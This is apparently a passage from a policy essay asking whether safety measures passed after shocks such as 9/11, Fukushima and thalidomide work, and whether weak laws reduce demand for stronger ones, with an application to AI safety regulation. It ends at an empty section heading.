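Taxpayers pay for levees, while AI developers and their customers would bear much of the cost of safety rules. Such rules might therefore be more popular with voters than levees, but face stronger opposition from organised interests.

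A government that passes an AI law after an accident may not give voters anything like a relief payment, so the prediction that they would reward it depends more on Olsen's survey ratings than on Healy and Malhotra's election results. None of these experiments tested whether voters would reward an effective law more than an ineffective one.

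## How well measures passed after a shock have worked

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines serving the United States fitted stronger cockpit doors. The government also expanded its force of air marshals, armed officers who fly among the passengers, from 33 to at least 2,500. Both measures were meant to stop hijackers from flying another airliner into a building. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller have compared their costs and benefits, and consider the doors a bargain and the marshals a waste of money. Because both measures followed the same shock, alarm alone cannot explain the difference.

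### Doors, marshals and checkpoints

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, avoid predicting how often terrorists will attack. They instead work out how often terrorists would have to attack for a measure to be worth its cost:

break-even attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (risk reduction × loss from one attack)

Air marshals cost about $1.2 billion a year, including $250 million for the seats that airlines must give them free. Stewart and Mueller put the loss from a successful attack at $50 billion. They estimate that other precautions, from intelligence work to the cockpit door, would already foil about 93% of hijackings. Marshals probably travel on about 5% of flights. Even if they had a 10% chance of being on the right plane and always won the fight, they would raise the total by only about one percentage point:

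$1.2 billion ÷ (0.01 × $50 billion) = 2.4

The marshals are therefore worth their cost only if the country faces more than two such attacks a year. The one percentage point is rounded up from a best estimate of 0.6, and using 0.6 would raise the requirement to four attacks a year.

The table applies the same formula to other ways of protecting the cockpit. Secondary barriers are light gates that block the way to the cockpit while its door is open. The figures for doors are calculated from Stewart and Mueller's assumptions that the doors cost $300–500 million over ten years and stop 75% of the hijackers who reach them.

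| Measure | Yearly cost | Extra hijackings foiled | Attacks needed to justify the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 20 points | One every 250 years |
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 points | One every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 points | One every 45 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 a year |

Cockpit doors are better value than air marshals because they are cheap and protect every flight. The estimates of effectiveness are mostly judgement, but the gap between the two measures is too large for modest errors to close. Even if marshals foiled twice as many hijackings and each attack cost twice as much, there would still have to be more than one attack every two years to justify the marshals' cost. *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, an earlier paper by the same researchers,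 Stewart and Mueller, put the cost per life saved at $180 million for marshals and $800,000 for doors. American regulators usually accept $1–10 million per life saved.

The marshals were easier to justify in 2001. Airlines had until 2003 to install the doors, and based on the 2013 figures, about 27% of hijackings would have succeeded without the doors. Marshals would have stopped a tenth of those, so they would have been worth their cost if there was slightly less than one attack a year. An official in the autumn of 2001 could reasonably have feared that many. The government may have erred by keeping so many marshals after the doors were in place.

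The break-even calculation does not use the number of arrests marshals make. Defenders of the marshals, as in Police Magazine's *Fly the Deadly Skies* (2015), fairly object that critics judge the service by its arrests, since a successful deterrent may lead to none. Stewart and Mueller also tried a more generous assumption, that marshals foil or deter a quarter of the attacks that get past everything else. Even then, the country would have to face about 1.4 attacks a year for the service to break even.

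Passenger screening costs far more, about $3.5 billion a year. In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) examined how well it stops people from carrying bombs aboard. They assumed one determined attempt every six or seven years and a loss of $25 billion if an attempt succeeded. Under these assumptions, each dollar spent on screening returned about 15 cents in benefits, and each dollar spent on marshals returned two cents. Resistance by passengers and crew returned $140 per dollar because it costs almost nothing. Passengers and crew subdued the men who tried to set off a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009.

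Screeners "often failed" to find hidden bombs in covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office. In their model, Stewart and Mueller assume that checkpoints catch only 30% of bombers, although a former chief risk officer of the Transportation Security Administration put the figure at 75–85%. In that model, the chance of foiling a bomber would fall only from 93% to 90% if checkpoints caught nobody.

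This doesn't justify abolishing checkpoints, because the model describes an attacker whom security has failed to deter, and many more people might try to bring bombs aboard if there were no screening. Stewart and Mueller allow for this by assigning half of each measure's cost to deterrence, which is reasonable only if deterrence is worth about as much as detection.

The best candidate for security theatre is a $200 million programme in which officers watched passengers for suspicious behaviour. The GAO reviewed more than 400 studies and found that people use behavioural cues to spot deception no better than chance, or only slightly better. Taking off shoes at the checkpoint made no difference to overall risk in Stewart and Mueller's model.

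Airport delays may even have killed people by leading some travellers to drive. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) cites an estimate of 500 or more extra road deaths a year. At Stewart and Mueller's value of $6.5 million per life, those deaths would cost almost as much as the checkpoints. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) found a larger effect at first, with 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all. But that total includes deaths that occurred because people were afraid to fly and drove instead, so the new security rules caused only some of them.

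Officials have slowly begun to relax the rules. In September 2026, Hirasuna reported on new programmes and technology that could make this possible (*TSA considers easing some airport security rules 25 years after 9/11*, 2026). Members of PreCheck, which gives travellers considered low-risk a quicker check, may be the first to benefit, according to CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles* (2026). The limit of 3.4 ounces on other liquids remains, two decades after the plot that prompted it. Stewart and Mueller estimate that PreCheck slightly improved security while saving money, because screeners could spend more time on riskier passengers.

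### Child-abduction alerts

In January 1996 someone abducted and murdered nine-year-old Amber Hagerman in Arlington, Texas. A local woman suggested that radio stations broadcast appeals when a child was abducted. Her idea became the AMBER Alert, which now reaches phones and road signs in all 50 states. In *30 Years of AMBER Alerts* (2026), the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children credits the alerts with turning communities into search teams.

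In 2008, criminal justice researchers Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller called the alerts "crime control theater", meaning a measure that responds to public emotion and appears to address a crime, but fails to do so and has unintended consequences. According to Pacific Standard's *Crime Control Theatre*, they argued that an alert can save a child from a murderer only if several unlikely things happen almost at once. For example, police must get a useful description while they still know very little, and a stranger then has to recognise the child or the car.

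Child abduction alerts usually go out late. According to NBC Connecticut, FBI research found that 74% of abducted children who were murdered died within three hours of disappearing. In 2023, 60% of alerts with known timings took more than three hours to go out.

Most of the children whom AMBER Alerts help to find may not have been in great danger. Griffin (2010), in *Empirical Examination of AMBER Alert Successes*, examined 333 publicised successes and found that few involved a clear threat to life. Griffin, Williams and Kadleck (2022), in *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined*, studied 472 alerts from 2012 to 2015 to see whether the system had improved. The abductor's relationship to the child best predicted a safe recovery. Cases in which the alert helped looked much like cases in which the child came home safely without it.

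The defenders' best evidence is individual recoveries. In 2023 the authorities recovered children in 183 alert cases and credited the alert in 49. In 11 of those 49, the abductor let the child go after hearing the alert. John Bischoff of the National Center told NBC Connecticut that police have to decide without hindsight, and that more than 1,200 recovered children would disagree with the critics.

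Griffin's studies of AMBER Alerts are convincing about typical abductions but less so about rare ones, because they relied on news reports, in which two abductions can look similar even if one abductor is far more dangerous. A cheap system also doesn't need to save many lives to be worth its cost. If a life is valued at $6.5 million, saving one child every two years would justify spending about $3 million a year. The alerts are therefore probably a weak measure rather than a purely symbolic one, although the official count of "rescued" children greatly exaggerates their effect.

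Exaggerating what the alerts achieve also does harm. *Fear, Hype, and Stereotypes*, a law review article, warns that overselling them lets parents assume the government has solved the problem and draws attention away from abductions by relatives, which are far more common. Families may also expect too much. In October 2023 Wisconsin officials refused to issue an alert for five-year-old Prince McCree because they knew too little about a suspect, and searchers found him dead the next day. Gaétane Borders, who campaigns for missing children of colour, told NBC Connecticut that families would want an alert even if they knew the odds, calling it "the greatest symbolic way for the nation to show that they care".

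### Nuclear power after two accidents

Nuclear accidents have led governments to make reactors safer, and also to close them or stop building them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators demanded better training for operators, clearer control rooms and better emergency plans. Utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. After a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, American regulators required plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready.

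These reforms addressed things that had gone wrong, but it is hard to prove they worked. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and have run for more than 4,500 since without an accident as serious. That record is encouraging, but luck could explain it. Even if the risk had stayed the same, there would be about a 10% chance that the wait after the first accident would be at least nine times as long as the wait before it.

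Germany responded to Fukushima by closing eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and deciding to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data and machine learning to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They concluded that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of this cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. According to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, they estimated 1,100 such deaths a year.

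Germany's coal output stayed roughly level from 2010 to 2017, while its renewable capacity more than doubled. The extra deaths are therefore those Germany would have avoided by burning less coal, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the model predicts what would have happened. The later journal version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), gives a lower cost of €3–8 billion a year.

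Even the lower figure is hard to justify by the danger of accidents. Suppose a major accident would cost €500 billion, and that closing ten reactors removed all the risk they posed. The closures would break even if the ten reactors together had a 0.6% to 1.6% chance of such an accident each year, or one accident every 600 to 1,700 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years with two accidents on that scale (Chernobyl and Fukushima), or about one every 7,000 reactor-years.

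It is less clear how much alarm about Fukushima is to blame. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had negotiated a phase-out about a decade earlier, with 2022 as the final date. Angela Merkel's government then extended the life of the newest reactors into the 2030s, and after Fukushima it returned to a version of the original plan. The response to Fukushima left Germany with many fewer years of nuclear power than the extension would have allowed, but it changed much less relative to the original plan.

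In 2015, 81% of German residents supported the policy. Jarvis and colleagues suspect that people overestimated the danger of accidents and paid too little attention to air pollution. But some supporters may have highly valued getting rid of nuclear waste or no longer having to fear an accident.

Closing reactors also did harm in Japan. Jarvis and colleagues cite research that found electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather.

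### The drug law of 1962

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. In October 1962, after the danger became widely known, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendment, which required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

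Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the law a second and worse tragedy. They argue that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the first and has led to deaths for six decades by keeping useful drugs off the market. Requiring proof of effectiveness is indeed an odd response to thalidomide, which was dangerous rather than useless, and Kelsey had already blocked it under the existing rules.

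But the manufacturer had given thalidomide to American doctors to test before the FDA approved it, and some American babies were born with defects as a result. The 1962 law tightened control over such trials and generally required patients' consent, so the critics are wrong if they mean that nothing in the law addressed the disaster.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of the law's harms. He found that companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, but 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he also concluded that the law doubled the cost of developing a drug and did not reduce the share of drugs that were ineffective. He put the net harm from sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

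Some of the decline in new drugs may have had other causes. New combinations and other minor products had already fallen from 352 a year in 1955–58 to 239 a year in 1959–62. But drugs with new active ingredients, which matter most, had no such earlier decline, so Peltzman's case is strongest for them.

His claim about ineffective drugs is more doubtful. The law led the FDA to review the drugs already on sale, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective. Both findings could be right if the ineffective products were mostly older ones. Even so, the review gave the FDA grounds to remove many drugs that didn't work, a large benefit that he leaves out.

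The law changed how companies test drugs, so it was clearly not symbolic, though it may have been excessive. It is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that alarm produces symbolic measures, but not to the claim that alarm produces overreaction.

### The problem of chosen cases

Critics of hurried laws can cite pit bull bans, air marshals, child-abduction alerts and Germany's reactor closures, while defenders can cite reinforced cockpit doors, reactor safety rules and perhaps the drug law. These examples don't show how often alarm leads to bad policy, because each side chose its cases after seeing how they turned out.

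Research on crime control theatre selects for failure, because a law counts as theatre only if it doesn't work. Krauss, Cook and colleagues, in *The Public's Perception of Crime Control Theater Laws*, asked 540 people about five such laws and five others. People supported the theatre laws more and thought they worked better. This is good evidence that popularity is a poor guide to results, but it doesn't show that laws passed after a crisis fail more often than laws passed in calm times.

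In a fairer study, researchers would list every law passed on some subject over several decades and record which ones followed a shock. Other researchers, who didn't know which laws those were, would then estimate the effect of each. They would have to compare laws that address similar dangers, because the effects of a law against terrorism are harder to measure than those of a law against drink-driving.

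The 2008 paper by Stewart and Mueller provides some of the data needed to judge such measures. It lists the cost per life saved, in 1995 dollars, of several dozen American safety rules. Two rules from 1984 did very well by this measure. Fire-resistant seat cushions on aircraft cost $600,000 per life saved, and emergency lighting along the floor cost $700,000. The Federal Aviation Administration adopted both after a 1983 fire on an Air Canada flight killed 23 of the 46 people aboard.

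Some of the worst results came from routine rules on industrial chemicals. A 1987 limit on workplace formaldehyde cost more than $100 billion per life saved, although such extreme figures depend on rough guesses about very small cancer risks. These examples are also hand-picked, but they show that anyone comparing measures passed after a shock with rules made in calm times cannot assume the calm-time rules are good.

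The cases only partly support the common claim that governments do better after a crisis if someone has already designed a response. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was before the Senate when the thalidomide story broke, which helped Congress pass a detailed law quickly. But Kefauver had been concerned mainly with high prices and useless medicines, so the law only loosely fitted the disaster. Germany also had a plan ready in 2011, but a plan prepared in advance can be meant for a different problem or simply be bad.

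The better measures were more often in place when the danger arose. Every flight has a cockpit door and every seat has a cushion, but few flights have a marshal and most alerts go out too late to stop a murder. The best measures were also fairly cheap and let people carry on much as before.

The most harmful measures did damage by changing what people and companies did. Germans burned coal instead of using nuclear power, American travellers drove instead of flying, and patients went without drugs that companies would otherwise have developed. An official who counts only the accidents a rule would prevent will miss these harms, which may be larger than the original danger.

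Governments can correct some of these mistakes more easily than others. The TSA can let passengers carry water again at any time, and Congress could cut the number of air marshals in its next budget. It is far harder to restart a reactor once its owner has begun to dismantle it, so a decision to close one needs better evidence.

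## Whether a weak measure reduces or builds demand for a stronger one

A government can correct a weak measure by passing a stronger one, as long as enough people still want it to. Critics of weak laws fear that people will stop wanting this, and they tend to combine three claims: that a visible measure calms people, that calmer people stop asking for more, and that a weak rule can lead firms to take less care than before. Any of these could be true without the others. Even if a law calms nobody, for example, legislators may not pass a stronger one because they want to move on to other issues.

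Researchers have tested the claim about fear in a large experiment and the claim about demand in many smaller ones, few of which involved laws. The claim about firms rests on a mathematical model.

### What calms people

Edelman thought that a visible measure could reassure the public whether or not it worked. In June 2020, as American states were lifting their first coronavirus lockdowns, researchers ran an experiment that bears on this. Each of 5,461 American adults read four short scenarios about an outbreak of a deadly infectious disease. The researchers randomly varied how fast the disease was spreading and how many people had caught it. In each scenario, the state government waited 10, 30 or 60 days, then did nothing, ordered social distancing or told people to stay at home. Two weeks later, new cases had fallen a lot, stayed the same or risen a lot.

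After each scenario, people rated their agreement with four statements about fear, such as that they felt frightened or needed to stock up on food. The outcome had by far the largest effect, with fear 30 to 35 percentage points less common when cases had fallen than when they had risen. A faster response reduced fear slightly. The choice of measure made little or no difference, even though one option was to do nothing. Democrats and Republicans reacted in much the same way, although they disagreed sharply about the real pandemic.

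This counts against the idea that any visible measure calms people. The results imply that residents would stay frightened if cases kept rising, even if their state closed almost everything. However, the same people approved more of the government when it responded quickly and strictly, although success again mattered most and raised approval by 26 points. An official may therefore gain approval from a gesture that does not reduce public fear.

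The experiment is harder to apply to catastrophic technological risk because every scenario stated the outcome, and nobody can report that an AI law has halved the chance of a disaster. Participants knew whether the danger was growing, so they had little need to judge it by what the government had done. Otherwise, they might have taken comfort from a strict-looking measure, as Edelman would expect, or stayed as worried as before. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by repeating the experiment without the last sentence of each scenario.

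A strict measure can also frighten people, because they may infer that officials think the danger is serious. The stay-at-home order may have comforted some people and alarmed others, so that its average effect was small. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Climate Policy*, see both possibilities in talk of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the atmosphere to limit warming. The prospect of this remedy may tempt people to put off cutting emissions. But scientists' willingness to consider something so drastic could shock people into taking the problem seriously, although Wagner and Zeckhauser thought the public had not yet drawn that conclusion. A law that let officials shut down AI systems in an emergency might have either effect.

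### One action and then none

If a weak measure does calm people, the best-known reason to expect them to lose interest in a stronger one is single-action bias. Weber, the psychologist who coined the phrase in 1997, describes it as a tendency to take one step against a danger and then stop, even when further steps would help (Weber 2006). The one step need not be the most effective. In this account, worry alerts people to a danger, and any protective action relieves the worry.

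The idea is well known, but the evidence for it is thin. Weber cites research on radiologists, who often stopped searching an X-ray once they had found one abnormality and so missed others. This may be a different effect, since a radiologist may stop because the search seems complete, without ever having felt worried. Her own research in the early 1990s found that farmers concerned about global warming usually changed how they farmed, changed how they sold their crops or lobbied for government help, but hardly ever did more than one of these. They may have felt that the danger had passed, but they may also have had limited money or thought that one change was enough for now.

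Weber's other evidence is two correlations from a later study of farmers. Those who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate (−0.52) and less likely to have crop insurance (−0.47). The reported significance levels suggest that the study covered only about 25 to 30 farmers. Storage also provides some of the same protection as insurance, because a farmer who can store grain doesn't have to sell it when prices are low, so farmers with storage may sensibly buy less insurance.

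Wagner and Zeckhauser extend the idea to climate policy. A homeowner, they write, may change the light bulbs and feel that this is enough, since "even a symbolic act may be sufficient". They suggest that policymakers may likewise subsidise clean technology and never put a price on carbon. They argue by analogy and offer no data. They also say that large energy users would oppose a carbon price, which could explain the same outcome more simply. A legislator who stops at subsidies may be as worried as ever but lack the votes for anything more. In that case, refusing the subsidies would not make a carbon price more likely.

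A much larger survey points the other way. *One and done?* (Noll, Filatova and Need, 2022) analysed answers from 4,688 households in flood-prone parts of the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands about eight structural changes to a home, such as raising the ground floor, strengthening the walls or fitting valves to stop water backing up through the pipes. Households were more likely to plan a change if they had already made others or were planning others at the same time. Once the analysis allowed for these links, worry about floods had much less influence on whether a household planned any particular change.

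These results don't show that the first change caused the later plans. Richer, handier or more cautious households would make more changes of every kind. Noll and colleagues also measured intentions rather than actions, and counted a household as intending a change even if it meant to wait more than two years. Still, the survey is evidence against a strong tendency to make one change and stop. A likely reason for planning several changes is that building jobs cost less when done together. Something similar may happen in government, where a second rule costs less to write and enforce once an agency has hired experts for the first. That would make a stronger law easier to pass, but it wouldn't increase demand for one.

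Demand for a stronger measure can also fall for reasons unrelated to the weak one. In an experiment that Weber describes, Argentine farmers who read a forecast of bad weather for the coming season became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although nothing political had changed. If people can worry about only so much at once, public interest in AI might fade after a law passes because a war or a recession has begun, and someone who looked only at the order of events would wrongly blame the law.

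### Licence and spillover

Psychologists have studied a broader version of the question in research on moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. In one study, a campaign persuaded residents to use less water, but they then used more electricity. In 2015 Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg pooled 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for publication bias in two ways. One correction reduced the effect to 0.18, and the other removed it.

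Behavioural spillover is the effect, good or bad, that changing one behaviour has on another. In 2019, Alexander Maki and colleagues pooled experiments on environmental behaviour. Programmes that encouraged one green behaviour slightly raised people's intentions to adopt others, on average, but those other behaviours hardly changed and, if anything, became slightly less common. This gap between intentions and behaviour is another reason to be cautious about the flood survey.

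Neither body of research provides much evidence that taking a small step makes people less willing, or more willing, to take a larger one. Most of the studies also concern people's own actions. A voter whose government passes an AI law has not taken the step personally, and so has less reason to feel virtuous or committed.

### A mild policy beside a costly one

The most relevant experiments, six reported in 2019, tested whether a "nudge" reduces support for a tax. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. This one would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and the tax was $40 per ton of carbon. Some people could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The later experiments instead varied which policy people considered first. Some also used two retirement policies, a mild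 one that enrolled workers in a savings plan and a costly one that raised social security contributions.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone or first | Support when the nudge was available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, replication | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed again | 45% | 26% |
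| The same tax, with an unrelated retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, varying the order | 61% | 43% |
| Social security tax, varying the order | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Social security tax, graduates of a policy school | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 70% | 60% |

Every related nudge reduced support for the tax, though several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The policy school graduates were no more resistant to the effect than anyone else, even though more than half had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

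The retirement nudge left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first also did not reduce support for the nudge, which about 86% of people backed in the environmental version whatever the order. Single-action bias does not easily explain this. If people wanted to do one thing about the climate and then stop, a tax should have satisfied them at least as well as a nudge. The researchers propose that the nudge gave people hope of solving the problem without paying for it. In most of the experiments, people rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax is far more effective.

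The last experiment tested that explanation. Among people told that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the nudge first without this information. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes worked equally well. Support for the nudge barely changed. So advocates may be able to back a weak policy without losing support for a strong one, if they say plainly how little the weak one will do. Campaigners and opposition parties have reason to say this, though ministers who want credit for a law have little.

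These are the best experiments on the question, and they support the fear that weak AI laws will lead to regulation fatigue. But the choices were hypothetical, and people made them within minutes of reading about the policies. A real law stays in force for years, during which people may become disappointed with it or learn from it what a better one would need. A carbon tax would also have cost the respondents money. An AI safety rule would cost most people much less, so they have less reason to prefer a cheaper substitute, although legislators under pressure from AI developers have more reason to do so.

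### Small first requests

Campaigners who hope that weak laws lead to strong ones can cite a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, who asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and their usual explanation is that people who do a small favour come to think of themselves as helpful or committed to the cause.

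The effect has proved far smaller than that first result suggested. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, with some studies showing that a small first request made people less likely to agree to a larger one. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all people agreed to the larger request, that correlation would mean that about 58.5% of those who had first received a small request agreed, compared with 41.5% of those who hadn't. The effect appeared only when the request was for a socially useful cause. The delay between the two requests made no difference, which mildly supports the hope that one law will lead to another years later.

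The same meta-analysis examined the opposite tactic, in which someone makes a very large request, expects a refusal and then asks for something smaller. This worked about as well, with a correlation of 0.15, but only if the smaller request came soon afterwards. A campaigner could therefore cite this research to support either starting with a modest testing law or demanding a ban on advanced AI and settling for a testing law. But it is weak evidence for either plan, because the experiments tested whether an individual who had agreed to something would agree to more, and a legislature's members and opponents may both have changed by the time a second bill arrives.

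### How much lost demand would matter

Even if a weak law reduces demand for a strong one, it may still be worth passing. Suppose that a weak law would remove 5% of some risk and a strong law would remove 50%, and that the strong law has a 40% chance of passing if the legislature rejects the weak one. Holding out for the strong law then removes 20% of the risk on average (0.4 × 50%).

If the legislature passes the weak law, that 5% is safe unless the strong law later replaces it. The average reduction would still be 20% if the chance of the strong law fell to one in three:

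(1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 5%) = 20%

The weak law is therefore worth passing unless it reduces the chance of the strong one by more than about seven percentage points. This threshold depends heavily on how much risk the weak law removes. If it removed 15% of the risk, it would be worth passing even if it cut the chance of the strong law by 25 points, but if it removed only 1%, a cut of just over one point would outweigh the benefit.

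Symbolic measures are thus much more vulnerable to this objection than weak ones. A law that does almost nothing is worth passing only if it barely reduces demand for a stronger one, while a law with a moderate effect can be worth passing even if it reduces that demand a lot. The nudge experiments found drops of 8 to 19 points in support for a tax, but the chance that a law passes may not fall by the same amount, because legislators often ignore popular proposals and sometimes pass unpopular ones. The calculation also somewhat undervalues a weak law by leaving out the risk it would reduce in the years before a strong one could take effect.

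### From Vienna to Montreal

The ozone treaties are a favourite example of a weak agreement that led to a strong one. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and exchange information, but did not require them to cut production of the chemicals destroying ozone. In September 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out.

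The binding Montreal Protocol followed the weaker Vienna Convention, so a weak agreement doesn't always end demand for a strong one. This doesn't show that the convention caused the protocol, because much else changed in the two and a half years between them. In May 1985, two months after governments met in Vienna, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, said it would support international limits. Either event might have led to a binding treaty without the Vienna meeting.

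The two treaties also had a common cause. Several governments wanted binding limits in 1985 but could not agree with the European Community on what form the limits should take, so the delegates in Vienna adopted what they could agree on and resolved to keep negotiating about CFCs. Demand for a stronger treaty therefore already existed, and the Convention helped governments act on it by setting out how to add a protocol and by keeping their scientists and officials talking. This probably saved some time, though nobody can say how much.

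Climate policy began similarly but went much worse. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and added binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol, and global emissions kept rising. The most obvious difference is that a few companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes, while almost the whole economy ran on fossil fuels. In both cases, the cost of the next step seems to have mattered more than the weakness of the first agreement. Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but they have no substitute to sell.

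### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A weak rule can also do harm without affecting public opinion. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a mathematical model with two firms. One builds a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can spend money to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. The government can set a minimum safety level for the general-purpose AI model, the final product or both.

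In a simple case, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the firms split equally. A firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Their payoffs are:

maker's payoff = final safety − (safety the maker adds)²

specialist's payoff = final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

Without regulation, each firm improves safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns. Each firm earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and adding *x* units costs it *x*². The marginal cost is therefore 2*x*, so both firms stop at 0.5. The final product has a safety level of 1.0, and each firm makes 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

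Now suppose the government requires the specialist's final product to reach a safety level of 0.9, below the 1.0 the firms had reached by themselves. The maker can now do nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist will do so because spending 0.81 to earn 0.90 is still slightly better than abandoning the product. The maker earns 0.90 without spending anything, and safety falls to 0.9.

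| Floor | Safety the maker adds | Final safety | Maker's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 on the final product only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 on the final product only | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 on the maker only | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 on the maker and 1.2 on the final product | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, a floor on the final product backfires if it is between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the maker earns more by carrying on as before, so the floor has no effect. Above 1.0, the floor makes the product safer, though the specialist pays for most of the improvement. A floor is "weak" here if it is below what the firms would have done anyway, and a weak floor does harm if it is high enough for the maker to rely on.

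In the last row of the table, floors on both firms raise safety to 1.2, and each firm makes 0.84, more than it made without regulation. The firms could not have reached this result by a simple promise, because without the floors one could take advantage of the other. If the maker had voluntarily added 0.6, the specialist would have done best to add only 0.5, which would have earned it 0.85. The maker would then have made 0.74, less than if it had never tried.

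In a model by Laufer and colleagues, both firms would be willing to pay for a law that makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain why some firms call for regulation. Sceptics such as Gillespie treat a company's support for a rule as a sign that the rule protects it from competitors. The firms in the model have no competitors to keep out but would still support the law, so industry support is poor evidence that a rule is merely for show.

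### How far the model applies

The example above keeps the split of revenue fixed, but Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over it after the government announces the rules. This can make the backfire much smaller. In one of their examples, safety is 0.5 without regulation, and the government sets a floor of 0.49 on the final product. The firms choose the split that maximizes their total profit, which raises the maker's share from 50% to about 88%. With this larger share, the maker still adds 0.245, almost as much as the 0.25 it added before. Safety falls only to 0.49, but the specialist's profit falls to zero.

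Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist will backfire in their model whenever costs take this form and a fixed split gives both firms a share. The range of harmful floors is wider when the maker's share is larger. They also solved almost 50,000 versions of a game in which firms invest in performance as well as safety. Floors just below the unregulated level of safety again backfired when they fell mainly on the specialist.

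Other assumptions matter more for catastrophic risk. The model treats safety as a single number that everyone can measure, and the firms always obey the law or leave the market. A maker has less reason to relax if it expects the specialist to cheat. The model also assumes that safety is profitable. If buyers paid nothing for it, both firms would add none without regulation, and no floor could make things worse. Buyers will pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they can't see a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Developers still take some precautions against catastrophe, perhaps from conscience or to protect their reputations, and a weak rule might displace them.

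The warning also concerns rules that apply only to companies that adapt AI models, so the theoretical model doesn't support a case against weak laws in general. New York's RAISE bill, which Salib defended, applied to developers of the most expensive AI models. In the example above, a minimum safety standard for the developer alone raised safety from 1.0 to 1.1.

The maker must also be able to pass the work on, which it can do even if the specialist is bad at it. If safety work cost the specialist ten times as much as in the example, floors on the final product between about 0.32 and 0.55 would still backfire, because the maker could push the specialist until it barely broke even. The problem disappears only when the specialist can do nothing at all about the danger. For example, a company that builds a medical chatbot can filter out some dangerous answers, but it cannot stop thieves from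 stealing the underlying model from its maker. A weak rule on the chatbot company would therefore give the maker no reason to cut its own precautions against theft.

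## How to tell a substantive measure from a symbolic one

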